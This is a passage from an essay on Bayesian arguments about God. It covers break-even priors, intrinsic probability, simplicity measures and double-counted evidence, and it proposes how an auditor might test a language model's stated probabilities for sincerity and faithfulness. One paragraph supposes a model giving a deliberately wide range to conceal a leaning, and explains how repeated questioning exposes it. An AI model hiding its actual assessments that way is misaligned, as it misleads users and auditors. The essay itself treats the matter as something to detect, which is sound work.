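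A well-known weakness of the law of likelihood is that anyone can invent a rival hypothesis that fits the evidence perfectly. The philosopher Deborah Mayo presses this objection in *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014). Tokhadze discusses a version in which a machine picks tickets 0, 4, 6 and 8 from a set of ten. If the machine gave each ticket a 50% chance, that exact selection had a probability of 1 in 1,024. If it was bound to pick those four, the probability was 1. The evidence therefore favours the second hypothesis by a factor of 1,024, but any other selection would have favoured a matching hypothesis just as strongly. The machine would have to pick the same four tickets again before anyone had good reason to believe it was bound to pick them.

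### Two arguments about theism

Ben Page's *Arguing to Theism from Consciousness* shows how a philosopher can argue about the evidence without defending a prior. Page starts with a perfect agnostic, who gives theism and naturalism 50% each, and asks how the existence of conscious creatures should change those credences. In the first version, consciousness has a probability of 75% under theism and 50% under naturalism. The Bayes factor is therefore 1.5, which raises the agnostic's credence in theism to 60%. Page finds this version hard to evaluate, partly because God might have created nothing and because consciousness might be common in godless universes with other laws.

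A stronger version takes the actual laws of nature as given. Page argues that God would probably want conscious creatures, for example to have relationships with them, whereas evolution without God needed only brains that compute. A thought experiment from Pruss supports this. Few people would have moral qualms about running 100 billion random computer programs, which suggests that most people think conscious programs are extremely rare.

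Page draws these probabilities as sections of a bar instead of exact figures, since people can estimate them only roughly. For sceptics such as Oppy, who puts the prior of theism close to zero, Page redraws the bar with a small section for theism. The evidence still enlarges that section a good deal, but naturalism remains more probable. An agnostic and a sceptic can therefore agree about the evidence and still disagree about God.

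The factor itself is open to dispute. If the laws of nature guarantee consciousness, then consciousness is certain under both theism and naturalism, and the factor is 1. Page rejects such laws as ad hoc, but a naturalist who thinks consciousness is identical to the right kind of brain activity will put the factor much closer to 1. Page also assumes that theism and naturalism are the only options, which the philosopher Ted Poston calls a "useful falsehood".

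Donahue, who wrote about the divine psychology objection, drops that assumption in another paper on fine-tuning. PhilPeople, an online index of philosophers' work, lists the paper as forthcoming. The reason for dropping the assumption is that evidence can favour one explanation over a second without ruling out others. For example, a prosecutor who shows that the evidence fits murder by the defendant better than suicide has not ruled out an accident or another killer. Donahue therefore compares theism with four other explanations of fine-tuning: that the universe is a computer simulation, that it is a conscious agent that designed itself, that it exists because its existence is good, and that its laws steer it towards life.

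Writing each comparison in odds form shows where the disagreement lies. Laws that steer the universe towards life predict life at least as well as theism does, so fine-tuning can't favour theism over them, and the argument has to be about priors. Donahue gives such laws a tiny prior because laws that steer the universe could have steered it towards anything.

Donahue concludes that theism does better than each of its four rivals, but concedes that this doesn't make theism probable. If each rival had a probability of 15%, the four would total 60%, leaving at most 40% for theism. A model that reports only pairwise ratios could therefore favour theism in every comparison even though theism was probably false.

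### The break-even prior

Suppose a model gives a factor between 2 and 100 for how much fine-tuning favours theism over naturalism, and a factor between 0.01 and 0.5 for suffering, which counts against theism. If the two factors can be multiplied, the combined factor lies between 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 and 100 × 0.5 = 50.

The user can then work out which prior would leave theism at exactly 50%. Posterior odds of 1 require prior odds of 1/B, where B is the combined factor, so this break-even prior is

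$$p = \frac{1}{1 + B}$$

If B is 0.02, the posterior probability of theism exceeds 50% only if its prior was above about 98%, but if B is 50, a prior of just over 2% is enough.

Statisticians call this kind of calculation reverse-Bayes. *Reverse‐Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Held, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) traces it to I. J. Good, who applied it more than 70 years earlier to extrasensory perception (ESP). If someone correctly guesses n random digits in a row, and ESP would guarantee success, the evidence favours ESP over chance by a factor of 10ⁿ. After three correct guesses, ESP is still less likely than not for anyone whose prior odds were below 1 in 1,000. After twenty, this is true only for people whose prior odds were below 10⁻²⁰. Sceptics and believers needn't agree on a prior, but they have to defend having prior odds above or below that threshold.

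Held and colleagues note that some statisticians consider the method cheating, because it lets people choose a prior that gives the answer they want. It would be cheating to present the break-even prior as one's own, but reporting it as a threshold shows what someone would already have to believe to accept the conclusion. A result that only just meets the usual standard of statistical significance is weaker evidence than most readers would guess. In *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*, David Colquhoun calculates that, for a typical design, a researcher with such a result who wants no more than a 5% risk that the effect is illusory must have been 87% sure of the effect beforehand.

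The break-even prior is more informative than a posterior because it doesn't depend on the model's own prior. With a prior of 20%, the model would have reported a posterior between 0.5% and 93%, which doesn't directly help anyone with a different prior. From the break-even range, a user with a prior of 1% can see that theism stays below 50% even if both factors are as favourable to it as the model allows. A user who starts at 99% will stay above 50%. For users with priors between about 2% and 98%, whether theism ends up above 50% depends on where the true factors lie within their ranges, so the model's evidence can't settle the question until someone narrows those ranges.

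No break-even prior will change the mind of someone who gives theism a probability of zero. Oppy may be an example, since Page reports that Oppy thinks naturalism is necessarily true and so sees no coherent way to give God's existence a probability above zero.

### The audit step by step

An audit of this kind has seven steps. They mostly test sincerity, though two also help test faithfulness. None can test calibration on the question of God.

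1. The model defines the hypotheses before it considers any evidence. This matters even to defenders of fine-tuning arguments. Collins (2008), in *Clarifying the Case for Cosmic Design*, agrees that fine-tuning gives no reason to believe in a "generic design hypothesis". A fixed definition is a test of sincerity, because the model can't switch to a more convenient version of theism halfway through.

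2. It lists the rivals, including a place for explanations nobody has thought of. It should do this in advance too, so that it can't add a hypothesis like the one about the four tickets after seeing the evidence. This is again a matter of sincerity.

3. It gives a range for each Bayes factor and a reason for each end. A sincere range is as wide as the model's internal state supports. An auditor can separately test calibration by asking for 90% ranges on questions with known answers, and counting how many contain the truth.

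4. It states which pieces of evidence overlap. If it has just said that two overlap and then multiplies their factors as though they didn't, its stated reasons probably did not produce its answer. That is evidence against faithfulness.

5. It names the input that matters most. In the example, both ranges span a factor of 50, so the model should say that neither matters more. If it names suffering instead, an auditor can test its faithfulness by changing the evidence about suffering and checking whether the answer moves more than it does after a similar change to fine-tuning.

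6. The auditor asks again in fresh conversations, with reworded questions. One useful change is to swap the hypotheses, since a factor of 5 for theism over naturalism should become 0.2 for naturalism over theism. If a model says "2 to 100" but its answers in other conversations run from 0.5 to 1,000, its stated range was too narrow to be a sincere report of a stable state.

7. The model may answer "no probability" at any step, provided it says why, so that the audit doesn't force it to give an insincere number. Page accepts that the argument from consciousness has nothing to offer people who think that nobody can judge what God would do.

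### Objections to ranges

A range can be as arbitrary as a point. The model in the example starts its range for fine-tuning at 2, but Sober has argued that nobody could have observed a universe without life, so observing this one is not evidence either way, which would make the factor 1. Weisberg (2005), in *Firing squads and fine-tuning*, answers that Sober's reasoning would rule out plainly correct everyday inferences. For example, a prisoner who survives a firing squad can reasonably suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose, even though he could not have noticed anything if he had died.

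An auditor can at least check how much a disputed end of a range matters. Lowering the bottom of the fine-tuning range from 2 to 1 raises the upper break-even prior only from 98% to 99%. Raising the top from 100 to a million lowers the other break-even prior from 2% to 0.0002%, which matters a great deal to someone whose prior is 1 in 1,000. The model therefore needs a good reason to stop at 100. It could cite an argument from the debate over physical constants, that a 1% credence in deeper laws that make life likely limits the factor to about 100.

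Rough comparisons can also be useful where exact ones are impossible. Huang argues in a thesis that the law of likelihood suits the historical sciences, such as reconstructing the sounds of lost languages, because researchers in those fields can compare likelihoods only imprecisely.

A more technical objection is that Bayes factors depend on priors. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses, and we compare the hypothesis that it is biased with the hypothesis that it is fair. The probability of this result under the bias hypothesis depends on which biases we consider likely. If every chance of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the Bayes factor for bias is about 0.9, which slightly favours a fair coin. If the range is narrowed to between 0.5 and 0.7, it is about 4.4, which favours bias. *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* (2025) proves that, in a standard statistical model, such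 a reversal is possible for every statistically significant result.

The same problem arises for theism. In Adelstein's argument, the factor for suffering depends on how likely God would be to want a world that looks indifferent. A model that omits its prior for theism still has to state that probability, and its range of 0.01 to 0.5 might reflect doubt about it.

Wide ranges can also hide a view. A combined factor between 0.02 and 50 looks neutral because it allows the evidence to favour either side by a factor of up to 50. A model whose internal state strongly favoured naturalism could give that range to avoid controversy. The auditor can respond with narrower questions, such as whether the factor for suffering is more likely to be above or below 0.1. If the model answers "below" in nine conversations out of ten, it has a leaning that its range concealed. Such questions bring back some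 of the precision that the ranges were meant to avoid, but choosing a side of 0.1 commits the model to much less than giving a posterior of 0.11 does.

Finally, users often need a verdict, and a ratio can mislead people who treat it as one. Colquhoun describes an artificial court case in which the evidence favours guilt by a factor of 250, but the prior odds of guilt were 1 in 1,000, so the suspect is still four times as likely to be innocent as guilty. Gandenberger (2014), in *Why I Am Not a Methodological Likelihoodist*, offers a proof that no rule based on likelihoods alone gives good guidance about which hypotheses to accept.

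Tokhadze replies that people can sometimes compare two hypotheses without giving either a probability. If scientists judge two theories about equally plausible beforehand, a large Bayes factor is enough to make one more probable than the other. But Tokhadze gives fine-tuning as a case where people can't settle the ratio of the priors so easily.

Some users can still reach a verdict by using the break-even prior. Someone who starts at 1% already has one, and someone who starts at 30% only needs to decide whether the combined factor is above or below about 2.3. Users without a prior can't reach a verdict this way. The model could offer its own prior, but it would then have to explain why anyone should start there.

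## Whether anything can fix a prior for theism

If a model gives its own prior for theism, that prior needs a justification, because it can matter more than the evidence. Suppose the evidence is 1,000 times as likely if theism is true as if it is false. A prior of 1/2 gives a posterior of 99.9%, a prior of 1/100 gives 91%, and a prior of one in a million gives only 0.1%.

Strong enough evidence would make these differences unimportant. Evidence that multiplied the odds of theism by a billion would raise even the lowest of the three priors to 99.9%. *The intrinsic probability of theism* (Miller 2018), a survey of the subject, describes two philosophers' argument that the evidence for Jesus's resurrection is nearly this strong. Few people outside Christianity agree, so most users can't ignore the prior. Nor can a model avoid having a prior by leaving it unstated. If it reports a posterior of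 0.11 and that the evidence halves the odds of theism, those two figures imply a prior of about 0.2.

Philosophers have no records from which to estimate a prior for theism, so they look at the content of the hypothesis. They call its probability before any evidence its intrinsic probability. Miller argues that science needs such judgements too. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, so scientists' preference for simple curves can't come from the data. This shows that some hypotheses deserve higher priors than others, but not which ones. Philosophers have proposed several rules for deciding, and a good test of each is whether it constrains people who dislike its result.

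### Dividing the probability equally

Under the principle of indifference, people should give equal probabilities to options when they have no reason to prefer any of them. Theism and its denial then get 1/2 each, which is the prior Unwin used. But if someone instead lists theism, naturalism, a creator who doesn't care about morality, and an impersonal force that brings about whatever is good, theism gets 1/4, even though nobody has learned anything new about God.

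Poston (2020), in *The intrinsic probability of grand explanatory theories*, compares the first division, between theism and its denial, to a mistake about dice. A person could divide the outcomes of a roll into "one" and "not one" and give each a probability of 1/2, but "not one" covers five faces. The denial of theism likewise covers many theories. However, someone has to draw up the list of explanations of the universe, whereas the number of faces on a die is already known.

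Poston sets a prior for theism by first ruling out theories that leave a finite limit unexplained, such as a committee of gods with no reason for its exact size. Three theories remain: theism, a naturalism on which there are many universes and every possibility occurs in one of them, and axiarchism, the view that the universe exists because it is good that it should. Poston gives each a prior of 1/3.

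People whose theories Poston excludes have little reason to accept the list. For example, a naturalist may believe in a single universe whose constants have no explanation, which Poston calls implausible before considering any evidence. Poston also excludes Zoroastrianism, because its spirit of destruction is powerful but limited and nothing explains where the limit lies.

Poston allows that the list may be too short and says it makes little difference to the project whether the prior for theism is around a third, a tenth or a hundredth. How much difference it makes depends on the strength of the evidence. The table shows the posterior for theism when the evidence favours it over the other options, taken together, by a factor of 10 or 1,000.

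| Equally probable options | Prior for theism | Posterior, factor of 10 | Posterior, factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 33% | 83% | 99.8% |
| 4 | 25% | 77% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 10% | 53% | 99.1% |
| 100 | 1% | 9% | 91% |

The principle of indifference can contradict itself even when everyone agrees on the list of possibilities. In an example that Poston borrows, a car takes between one and two minutes to travel a mile, so its average speed is between 30 and 60 miles an hour. If all speeds are equally likely, there is a 50% chance that it averaged less than 45, which means it took more than 80 seconds. If all times are equally likely, that chance is 67%. Poston would use the principle only where people understand which features are explanatory. For theories of everything, he thinks the right questions are whether the basic power belongs to an agent and, if not,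 whether it is a principle about value. Other philosophers start by asking whether mind or matter came first, and they reach a different prior.

### Whether unlimited power is simple

Swinburne relies on simplicity. He prefers hypotheses with few entities, few kinds of entity, few properties and mathematically simple laws, and argues that theism is simple because it posits just one being with one basic property, unlimited power to act on its intentions. He derives God's knowledge and goodness from that property. He also argues that unlimited power is simpler than any large but limited amount, just as a particle with zero mass is simpler than one with a mass of 0.34127 units. He says a particular limit would need an explanation that unlimited power does not.

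Jeremy Gwiazda (2009), in *Richard Swinburne, The Existence of God, and Principle P*, rejects this preference for the infinite, arguing that neither mathematics nor the habits of scientists support it. Miller (2015), in *Is theism a simple hypothesis?*, sets out the details. Swinburne says that people can understand infinity without understanding a huge number such as a googolplex, but they can also understand a googolplex without understanding infinity. Swinburne also seems to treat the number 1 as being as simple as zero. If so, a god with exactly one unit of power should be as simple as an unlimited one. Miller replies that such a weak god could hardly have made the universe, but that is a point about the evidence and leaves the two priors equal.

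Swinburne's examples from science are also doubtful. He says that medieval thinkers preferred an infinite speed of light to a large finite one that fitted their observations equally well. In *The fine-tuning argument*, M. C. Bradley (2002) points out that the medieval West's main source on optics, Alhazen, held that light takes time to travel. Those who disagreed could appeal to experience, since the flash of a distant cannon seems to arrive at once. Swinburne also says that physicists chose zero for the mass of the photon because zero is simple. Bradley answers that special relativity requires it, because a particle with any mass could be at rest in some frame of reference, and light is not at rest in any frame.

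Miller offers a better argument, which compares the hypothesis that all protons have the same charge with the hypothesis that exactly one proton has a different charge. Both fit the observations almost perfectly, since nobody would expect to have come across the one exception. The second hypothesis has as many versions as there are protons. Physicists still believe the first, so they must have given it a far higher prior than all the versions of the second combined. Miller concludes that people should likewise prefer a God whose power has no exceptions over the many possible gods whose power has some.

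This answers an objection that Carrier and others make, that a mind can be limited in countless ways but unlimited in only one. All the limited possibilities together can still be less probable than the unlimited one if each has a low enough prior. But the argument only favors theism over limited gods, and a naturalist can use it too, because "everything is natural" has no exceptions and theism adds one.

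### Gwiazda's sums and Swinburne's reply

Gwiazda also tried to put numbers on Swinburne's argument and found what looked like a contradiction. Swinburne (2011), in *Gwiazda on the Bayesian argument for God*, describes the problem and answers it. Let h be theism and e the general features of the world. Swinburne thinks that God would produce such a world with a probability of about 1/2, so

$$P(h\mid e) = \frac{P(e\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)} = \frac{1}{2}\times\frac{P(h)}{P(e)}$$

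A probability can't exceed 1, so before any evidence God can be at most twice as probable as the world. Gwiazda thought this absurd on Swinburne's own principles, because if simplicity determines priors, and God is very simple and the world very complicated, God should be far more than twice as probable.

Swinburne replies that simplicity directly determines priors only for ultimate explanations. Something complicated can get its probability from a simple cause likely to produce it. If the prior probability that God exists is 0.01, and God would make such a world with probability 0.5, the world has a prior of at least 0.005, however complicated it is.

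Gwiazda had also assumed that the priors of theism and its rival explanations must add up to 1. Swinburne points out that there might have been nothing to explain, and considers it very probable, before any evidence, that nothing at all would exist. He suggests priors of 0.01 for theism, 0.0005 and 0.00001 for two rival explanations, a negligible amount for a third, and 0.005 for a different kind of world without a god. That leaves about 0.98 for nothing. If each rival explanation would certainly produce the world, the posterior for theism is

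$$\frac{0.5\times 0.01}{0.5\times 0.01 + 0.0005 + 0.00001} \approx 0.91$$

These numbers are consistent, which resolves Gwiazda's objection. But a prior of 1% favors theism more than it appears to. Once people notice that something exists, they can rule out the possibility that was assigned 0.98, and the probability of theism rises to about 64% before they have considered what the world is like. The posterior is high because Swinburne makes theism 20 times as probable as its nearest rival. If that rival also had a prior of 0.01, the posterior would be 33%. A user who sees a model give a prior of 0.01 should therefore ask how it distributed the rest of the probability.

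### Too many gods

Bradley argues that even if simplicity is a good guide, it can't single out the God of traditional theism. Many other possible gods would have had the power to make this universe and the same reasons to do so. If simplicity gives all these hypotheses the same prior, each gets only a fraction of the total. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, including traditional theism, with a combined prior of 1/2. Traditional theism then has a prior of 1 in 2,000. Fine-tuning doesn't favor it over the others, because all of them predict fine-tuning equally well.

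Much of this depends on whether simplicity concerns the number of things or the number of kinds of thing. Swinburne thinks one god is simpler than many, and says that a theory with 333 gods raises the question of why there are 333. Bradley replies that a theory with one god equally raises the question of why there is one, and argues that only the number of kinds matters. If one, two or three thieves could have committed a burglary, simplicity is no reason to favour one. Physicists likewise readily accept billions of atoms that nobody will ever detect. Miller reports that philosophers generally agree that fewer kinds make a theory simpler in a way that counts in its favour, but still disagree about whether fewer things do.

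Counting properties is no easier. Langtry (2011), in *Swinburne on the Simplicity of Theism*, argues that Swinburne's account relies on an unclear notion of what it means for a hypothesis to postulate a property. Unlimited intentional power might be one property, or a short name for several. Poston adds that one of Swinburne's own standards, that more readily observable properties are simpler, counts against theism because God has no shape, colour or location.

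Gwiazda raises a related difficulty in *Richard Swinburne's argument to the simplicity of God via the infinite* (2009). Swinburne wrote in an earlier book that nobody can be both omniscient and perfectly free. He can avoid contradicting himself by limiting what God knows, but then God's knowledge is no longer simple in the way that unlimited knowledge is. Miller answers that a restricted claim can still be simple if it has no arbitrary exceptions, as in "God succeeds in everything he intends".

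Simplicity will seem to favour theism to someone who already thinks of God as one thing with one property, but not to someone who thinks of a mind as a collection of beliefs, desires and abilities. Swinburne's standards don't determine which way to count.

### Saying less about the world

The philosopher Paul Draper reduces Swinburne's standards to two, modesty and coherence. A modest theory has less content, so there are fewer ways for it to be wrong. A coherent theory has parts that fit together in a uniform way, though elsewhere in these debates "coherence" means that a person's probabilities obey the rules of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atheism and Agnosticism* presents Draper's argument that theism has a very low prior.

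Draper begins with two broad views about what came first. According to source physicalism, the physical world existed first and produced minds. According to source idealism, one or more minds existed first and produced the physical world. The two views are symmetrical and equally specific, so Draper gives them the same prior, which can't be above 1/2. Theism is a very specific form of source idealism, because it adds that there was only one such mind and that this mind is eternal, all-powerful, all-knowing and morally perfect. Theism is false if any of those additions is false, so Draper concludes that source physicalism starts out many times more probable than theism. If the evidence doesn't favour theism, theism is then very probably false, even if some third view is true.

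Everyone has to accept part of this argument, because a narrower claim can't be more probable than a broader one that contains it. But this rule doesn't determine how much less probable the narrower claim is. Suppose source idealism has a prior of 0.4. Theism adds that the first mind is the only one, that it has unlimited power and knowledge, and that it is perfectly good. If these claims have probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30%, each given the ones before it, theism has a prior of 0.012. If each probability is 90%, theism has a prior of 0.29.

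Poston defends something like the higher figures. He thinks a first mind with an unexplained limit is so implausible that theism gets most of source idealism's probability, and that God's other attributes follow from unlimited power. Draper allows that unlimited attributes are uniform, which supports theism's coherence. The dispute therefore returns to Swinburne's question of whether limits need explaining more than their absence does.

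*Fundamentality and the prior probability of theism* (2020) argues that the equal start needs more defence, given considerations about what is fundamental. A model that compares theism with naturalism also can't simply apply Draper's result, because naturalism is more specific than source physicalism. Source physicalism allows for immaterial souls produced by brains, and even for a god who emerged from matter. Naturalism rules these out, so its extra claims should lower its prior, as theism's do.

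Another of Draper's arguments avoids this problem by comparing theism with aesthetic deism, a view with almost the same content. On this view, an all-powerful and all-knowing being made the world but cares more about beauty or a good story than about anyone's welfare. The two views seem equally specific, so Draper gives them the same prior. They can't both be true if each describes the only creator, so neither can have a prior above 1/2. Swinburne objects that aesthetic deism is less simple, because an all-knowing being would see what is best and therefore want it, unless it also had some bad desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that knowing an action is good need not make anyone want to do it. Here too, a theist who accepts Swinburne's view of motivation has no reason to accept Draper's prior.

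The philosopher Robin Le Poidevin is more sceptical. He considers a broad theism, on which some being intentionally caused the universe and is the ultimate source of love and moral knowledge. He argues that nobody can show whether this view is more or less specific than its denial, so nobody has a firm basis for giving either the higher prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that factors other than specificity may matter. Le Poidevin could answer that specificity is the only standard everyone accepts.

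### Counting bits

Algorithmic information theory, a branch of computer science, offers an exact measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a description, K, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints it. One way to turn this into a prior is to halve the probability for each extra bit:

$$P(h) \propto 2^{-K(h)}$$

A hypothesis that needs 20 more bits than its rival starts out about a million times less probable.

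People who apply this to God often argue that a hypothesis containing a mind needs a long description. "God made the world" is a short sentence only because English speakers already know what a mind is. A programmer would have to spell out everything that lets a mind perceive, remember, want and plan, whereas the known laws of physics fit on a page. Adelstein thinks theism has a fairly high prior, but concedes in *Theism Isn't So Crazy* that it doesn't do well on measures of this kind. Richard Dawkins argues, without counting bits, that a mind as powerful as God's must be extraordinarily complex.

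Miller replies to Dawkins that part of what makes a brain complex is its physical structure, which God would lack. Miller also argues that a simple theory can have complicated consequences, as Newton's laws do, so a complex God wouldn't necessarily make theism a complex theory. But Miller admits that a mind may need many parts, and that much depends on whether "person" is a basic idea or made up of simpler ones.

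It is also unclear how to measure theism's complexity in bits. Miller doubts that anyone could objectively translate "God exists" into a programming language. One difficulty is that the program's length depends on whether it only has to describe God or has to do what God does. A short sentence can describe an all-knowing mind, but no program of any length could reproduce one. Such a mind would know which programs eventually stop running, and Alan Turing proved that no program can answer that question correctly in every case, even though the question can be defined in one line.

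The choice of language matters too. In a language with a single symbol for a perfect mind, theism would take very few bits to state. Defenders of the measure can point to a theorem that switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes any description length by at most a fixed number of bits. That difference is negligible for a very long file, but it can decide between two short hypotheses, because a shift of 100 bits changes the ratio of their priors by a factor of about 10³⁰.

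A commenter on *Theism Isn't So Crazy* imagines a multiverse containing every physical theory that some formal language can express, with every possible starting condition. The commenter argues that this may take longer to state than "an infinitely perfect being" but is much less ambiguous. A theist can reasonably reply that some true things are hard to state formally, so the measure constrains only people who already think a good hypothesis is one a computer could run.

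### Averaging over the rules

Adelstein responds to the disagreement by dividing his credence among the different measures of simplicity. Theism does badly on some and very well on others, and he arrives at his prior of "maybe 1%". As an invented example, suppose three measures give theism priors of 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million. Someone who trusts them equally should have a prior of about 3.4%, nearly all of it from the most favourable measure.

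This makes very low priors harder for sceptics to defend. Anyone who wants a prior of one in a million must give the favourable measure less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right, which is a lot of confidence to have in a disputed area of philosophy. But a sceptic can disagree with Adelstein without going that low. If the favourable measure gets a weight of 1% and the other two share the rest equally, the average falls to about 0.15%, and no further rule fixes the weights. The sceptic can also deny that any reasonable measure gives theism a probability as high as 1 in 10.

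Adelstein next argues from possible proofs. Philosophers have offered many arguments that God must exist, or must exist if anything does. If there is a 1% chance that one of them succeeds, he says, theism must have a prior of at least 1%. The inference is valid, but someone whose prior for theism is one in a million can accept it and give all those proofs together at most a one in a million chance of success. Possible disproofs also constrain the prior. If there is a 99.9% chance that God's attributes contradict one another, the prior can be at most 0.1%.

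He adds that most people believe in God, including many brilliant ones. That is a fact about the world, so it belongs with the evidence. A model that raised its prior for this reason and later treated religious belief as evidence would be counting the same fact twice.

### Checking a model's reason for its prior

No rule here requires a committed theist and a committed naturalist to start from the same prior. So when a model states a prior of 0.2, that prior is no better justified than one it leaves unstated. But if the model also gives its reason, an auditor can test whether it applies that reason consistently, by changing the list of hypotheses in repeated fresh conversations and checking which probabilities change.

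Suppose the model gives theism 0.2 and naturalism 0.8 when those are the only two options. The auditor then asks again with axiarchism added. Both numbers can reasonably fall, but naturalism should stay about four times as probable as theism, since nothing about either has changed. Priors of 0.17 for theism, 0.68 for naturalism and 0.15 for axiarchism would pass. If theism and naturalism both came out at 0.4, the auditor should ask why the model no longer favors naturalism.

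In another conversation, the auditor leaves out axiarchism and splits naturalism into a version with one universe and a version with many. This adds no new possibility, so the model's credence in theism should stay at 0.2. If it drops sharply, the model is probably dividing its credence according to the number of options listed.

Other changes test particular reasons. If the model's stated reason for calling theism probable is that unlimited power is simple, the auditor can add aesthetic deism, whose god has the same power. The model should give it a similar prior or explain the difference. If the stated reason for calling theism improbable is that it is so specific, the auditor can ask about a creator of any kind, which must be at least as probable as theism, and then ask how much naturalism's own specific claims lower its probability.

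A model could pass all of these tests while setting its prior by a rule that the user rejects. The user can still apply the model's Bayes factors to a different prior for the same hypotheses.

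## How the same evidence gets counted twice

A user who takes a model's Bayes factors and applies them to a different prior will normally multiply them together. That is correct only if the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent. If they overlap, the user counts the shared part twice.

### Computing the second factor

For any two pieces of evidence, the combined Bayes factor is

$$\frac{P(E_1\mid H_1)}{P(E_1\mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(E_2\mid E_1, H_1)}{P(E_2\mid E_1, H_2)}$$

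The second fraction compares how probable E₂ is under each hypothesis for someone who already knows E₁. If knowing E₁ doesn't change the probability of E₂ under either hypothesis, the two pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, and the second fraction is the ordinary factor for E₂.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a rare bird is in a park. A birdwatcher reports seeing it, and such a report is ten times as likely if the bird is there as if it isn't. Then a second birdwatcher reports it too. The table shows how much the second report adds, depending on how it came about.

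| Second report, given the first | Probability if the bird is there | Probability if it isn't | Second factor | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.9 | 0.09 | 10 | 50% |
| Partly dependent | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 13% |
| Copied from the first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9% |

In the middle case, the second birdwatcher did look, but had already heard about the first report and was inclined to see the same thing. Someone who read only the two reports might find them equally convincing in all three cases.

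Dependence can also make evidence stronger. Suppose the second birdwatcher is a rival who loves to prove the first one wrong. If the bird isn't there, the rival will probably say so, so the chance of a confirming report might be only 0.03. The second factor is then 30.

### Design counted twice

Arguments about God provide many chances to make this mistake. Some theists argue from the fine-tuning of the physical constants and also from the existence of living things. Suppose that life needs fine-tuned constants, and that naturalism gives such constants a probability of 1 in 1,000 and gives life a probability of 1/2 once the constants are right. Suppose also that theism gives the constants a probability of 1/2 and makes life certain once they are right. (All these numbers are invented.)

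In this example, fine-tuning is 500 times as probable under theism as under naturalism, so its factor is 500. Life considered by itself has a probability of 1 in 2 under theism and 1 in 2,000 under naturalism, so its factor is 1,000. Multiplying the two factors gives 500,000, which is too high. Life is improbable under naturalism mostly because the constants have to be right, and the first factor already covers that. Given fine-tuning, life multiplies the total by only 2, so the correct total is 1,000.

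The order of the evidence doesn't affect the total. Someone who starts with life gets a factor of 1,000, and fine-tuning then adds nothing, because life already guarantees it. *Four (Or So) New Fine-Tuning Arguments* notes that people generally assume fine-tuning should come first and biology second, and proposes arguments that take the same data in a different order. A model can use either order, as long as it computes each factor given the evidence before it.

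Dougherty and Poston (2008), in *A user's guide to design arguments*, find a further conflict between the two arguments. Both depend on the probability that life would develop without guidance in a fine-tuned universe, which nobody knows. If that probability is high, life needs no further explanation once the constants are right, and the biological argument is weak. If it is low, fine-tuning is an inefficient way to get life, so it is puzzling that God would use it. Dougherty and Poston conclude that a cumulative case for theism can't plausibly include both arguments, with one possible exception. They also think theists would have a good design argument of one kind or the other across a wide range of values for this probability.

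Ballivian (2019), in *Fine-tuning arguments and biological design arguments*, replies that God could have a reason to fine-tune the universe even if life remained unlikely without further help. A good chef sets the oven to the right temperature even though that alone doesn't make a good pizza likely, since the pizza also needs the right ingredients and baking time. God might likewise choose the right constants and then guide the development of life.

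This reply shows that the two arguments are compatible, but it requires an extra assumption about God. As Ballivian acknowledges, an all-powerful God could keep creatures alive in a badly tuned universe by a constant miracle, so the analogy works only if God wants life that nature can sustain. If that assumption has a probability of 10%, the factor for fine-tuning is roughly a tenth of what it would be if the assumption were certain. The combination of aims is also slightly odd, since this God wants nature to sustain life but has to intervene to produce it.

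An auditor can ask a model once for the disputed probability that life arises unguided, then use that answer in assessing both fine-tuning and biology. Otherwise the model might assume that unguided life is likely when it assesses fine-tuning and unlikely when it assesses biology.

### Evidence already in the prior

A fact can also count twice if it has already influenced the prior. Suppose a model's credence in theism is 0.1, which is low partly because of the suffering in the world. If the model treats 0.1 as its prior and then applies a factor of 1/10 for suffering, it ends at about 0.01. It would also count suffering twice if it took its prior from the share of philosophers who believe in God, since those philosophers had already thought about suffering.

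Nobody has a credence in God from before they knew about suffering or the existence of life, so we can't avoid counting this evidence twice by going back to the credence from before it came in. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. Someone who is already certain of a fact gives it a probability of 1 whether or not God exists, so its Bayes factor is 1 and it seems not to be evidence for anything. That can't be right, because scientists often support a new theory with facts they knew before anyone thought of it.

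Manley considers asking what someone would have believed if they had thought about the hypothesis before learning the fact. This doesn't quite work, because in the most similar situation where that happened, the person might have been slightly mad or had misleading evidence. Manley instead proposes using what he calls hypothetical priors, which people get by applying their actual standards for judging hypotheses to a body of information that leaves out the fact.

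Psychologists have found that people who know how something turned out tend to think it was likely all along, even when experimenters tell them to ignore the outcome. People also give higher probabilities to events they can easily imagine. Suffering and conscious life are so familiar that few people can picture the alternatives, and an all-powerful mind could have made worlds that nobody can picture. Manley thinks such biases can affect either side. A theist may find it obvious that God would allow this much suffering, and an atheist may find it obvious that matter would produce conscious beings sooner or later.

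Manley suggests a check he calls the goose principle. If a fact is evidence for a hypothesis, its absence would have been evidence against the hypothesis, and vice versa. Someone who says that apparently pointless suffering is no evidence against God should ask whether a world where all suffering had a clear point would have been evidence for God. If it would, that conflicts with their original claim.

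An auditor can do this check with numbers. Suppose a model gives theism a prior of 0.2, and gives the world's suffering a probability of 0.05 under theism and 0.5 under naturalism. Updating on the suffering then lowers theism to about 2%. A world without suffering would have raised theism to about 32%, because the probabilities of its absence are 0.95 and 0.5. Suppose that in another conversation the model instead puts theism at about 83% in such a world. With the same probabilities for suffering, that implies a prior of a little over 70%, which suffering would lower to about 20%. The stated prior of 0.2 therefore probably included suffering already, and updating on suffering again would count it twice. A fact and its absence needn't be equally strong evidence. In Manley's example, a dark and silent house is strong evidence that there is no enormous party for clowns inside, but lights and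 noise are only weak evidence that there is one.

Language models also have no credence in God's existence that predates their knowledge of suffering. They learn from text by people who knew about suffering and had often made up their minds about God partly because of it. A model asked to set suffering aside can give a different number, but that doesn't show it has removed suffering's influence.

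### Leaving out the unfavourable details

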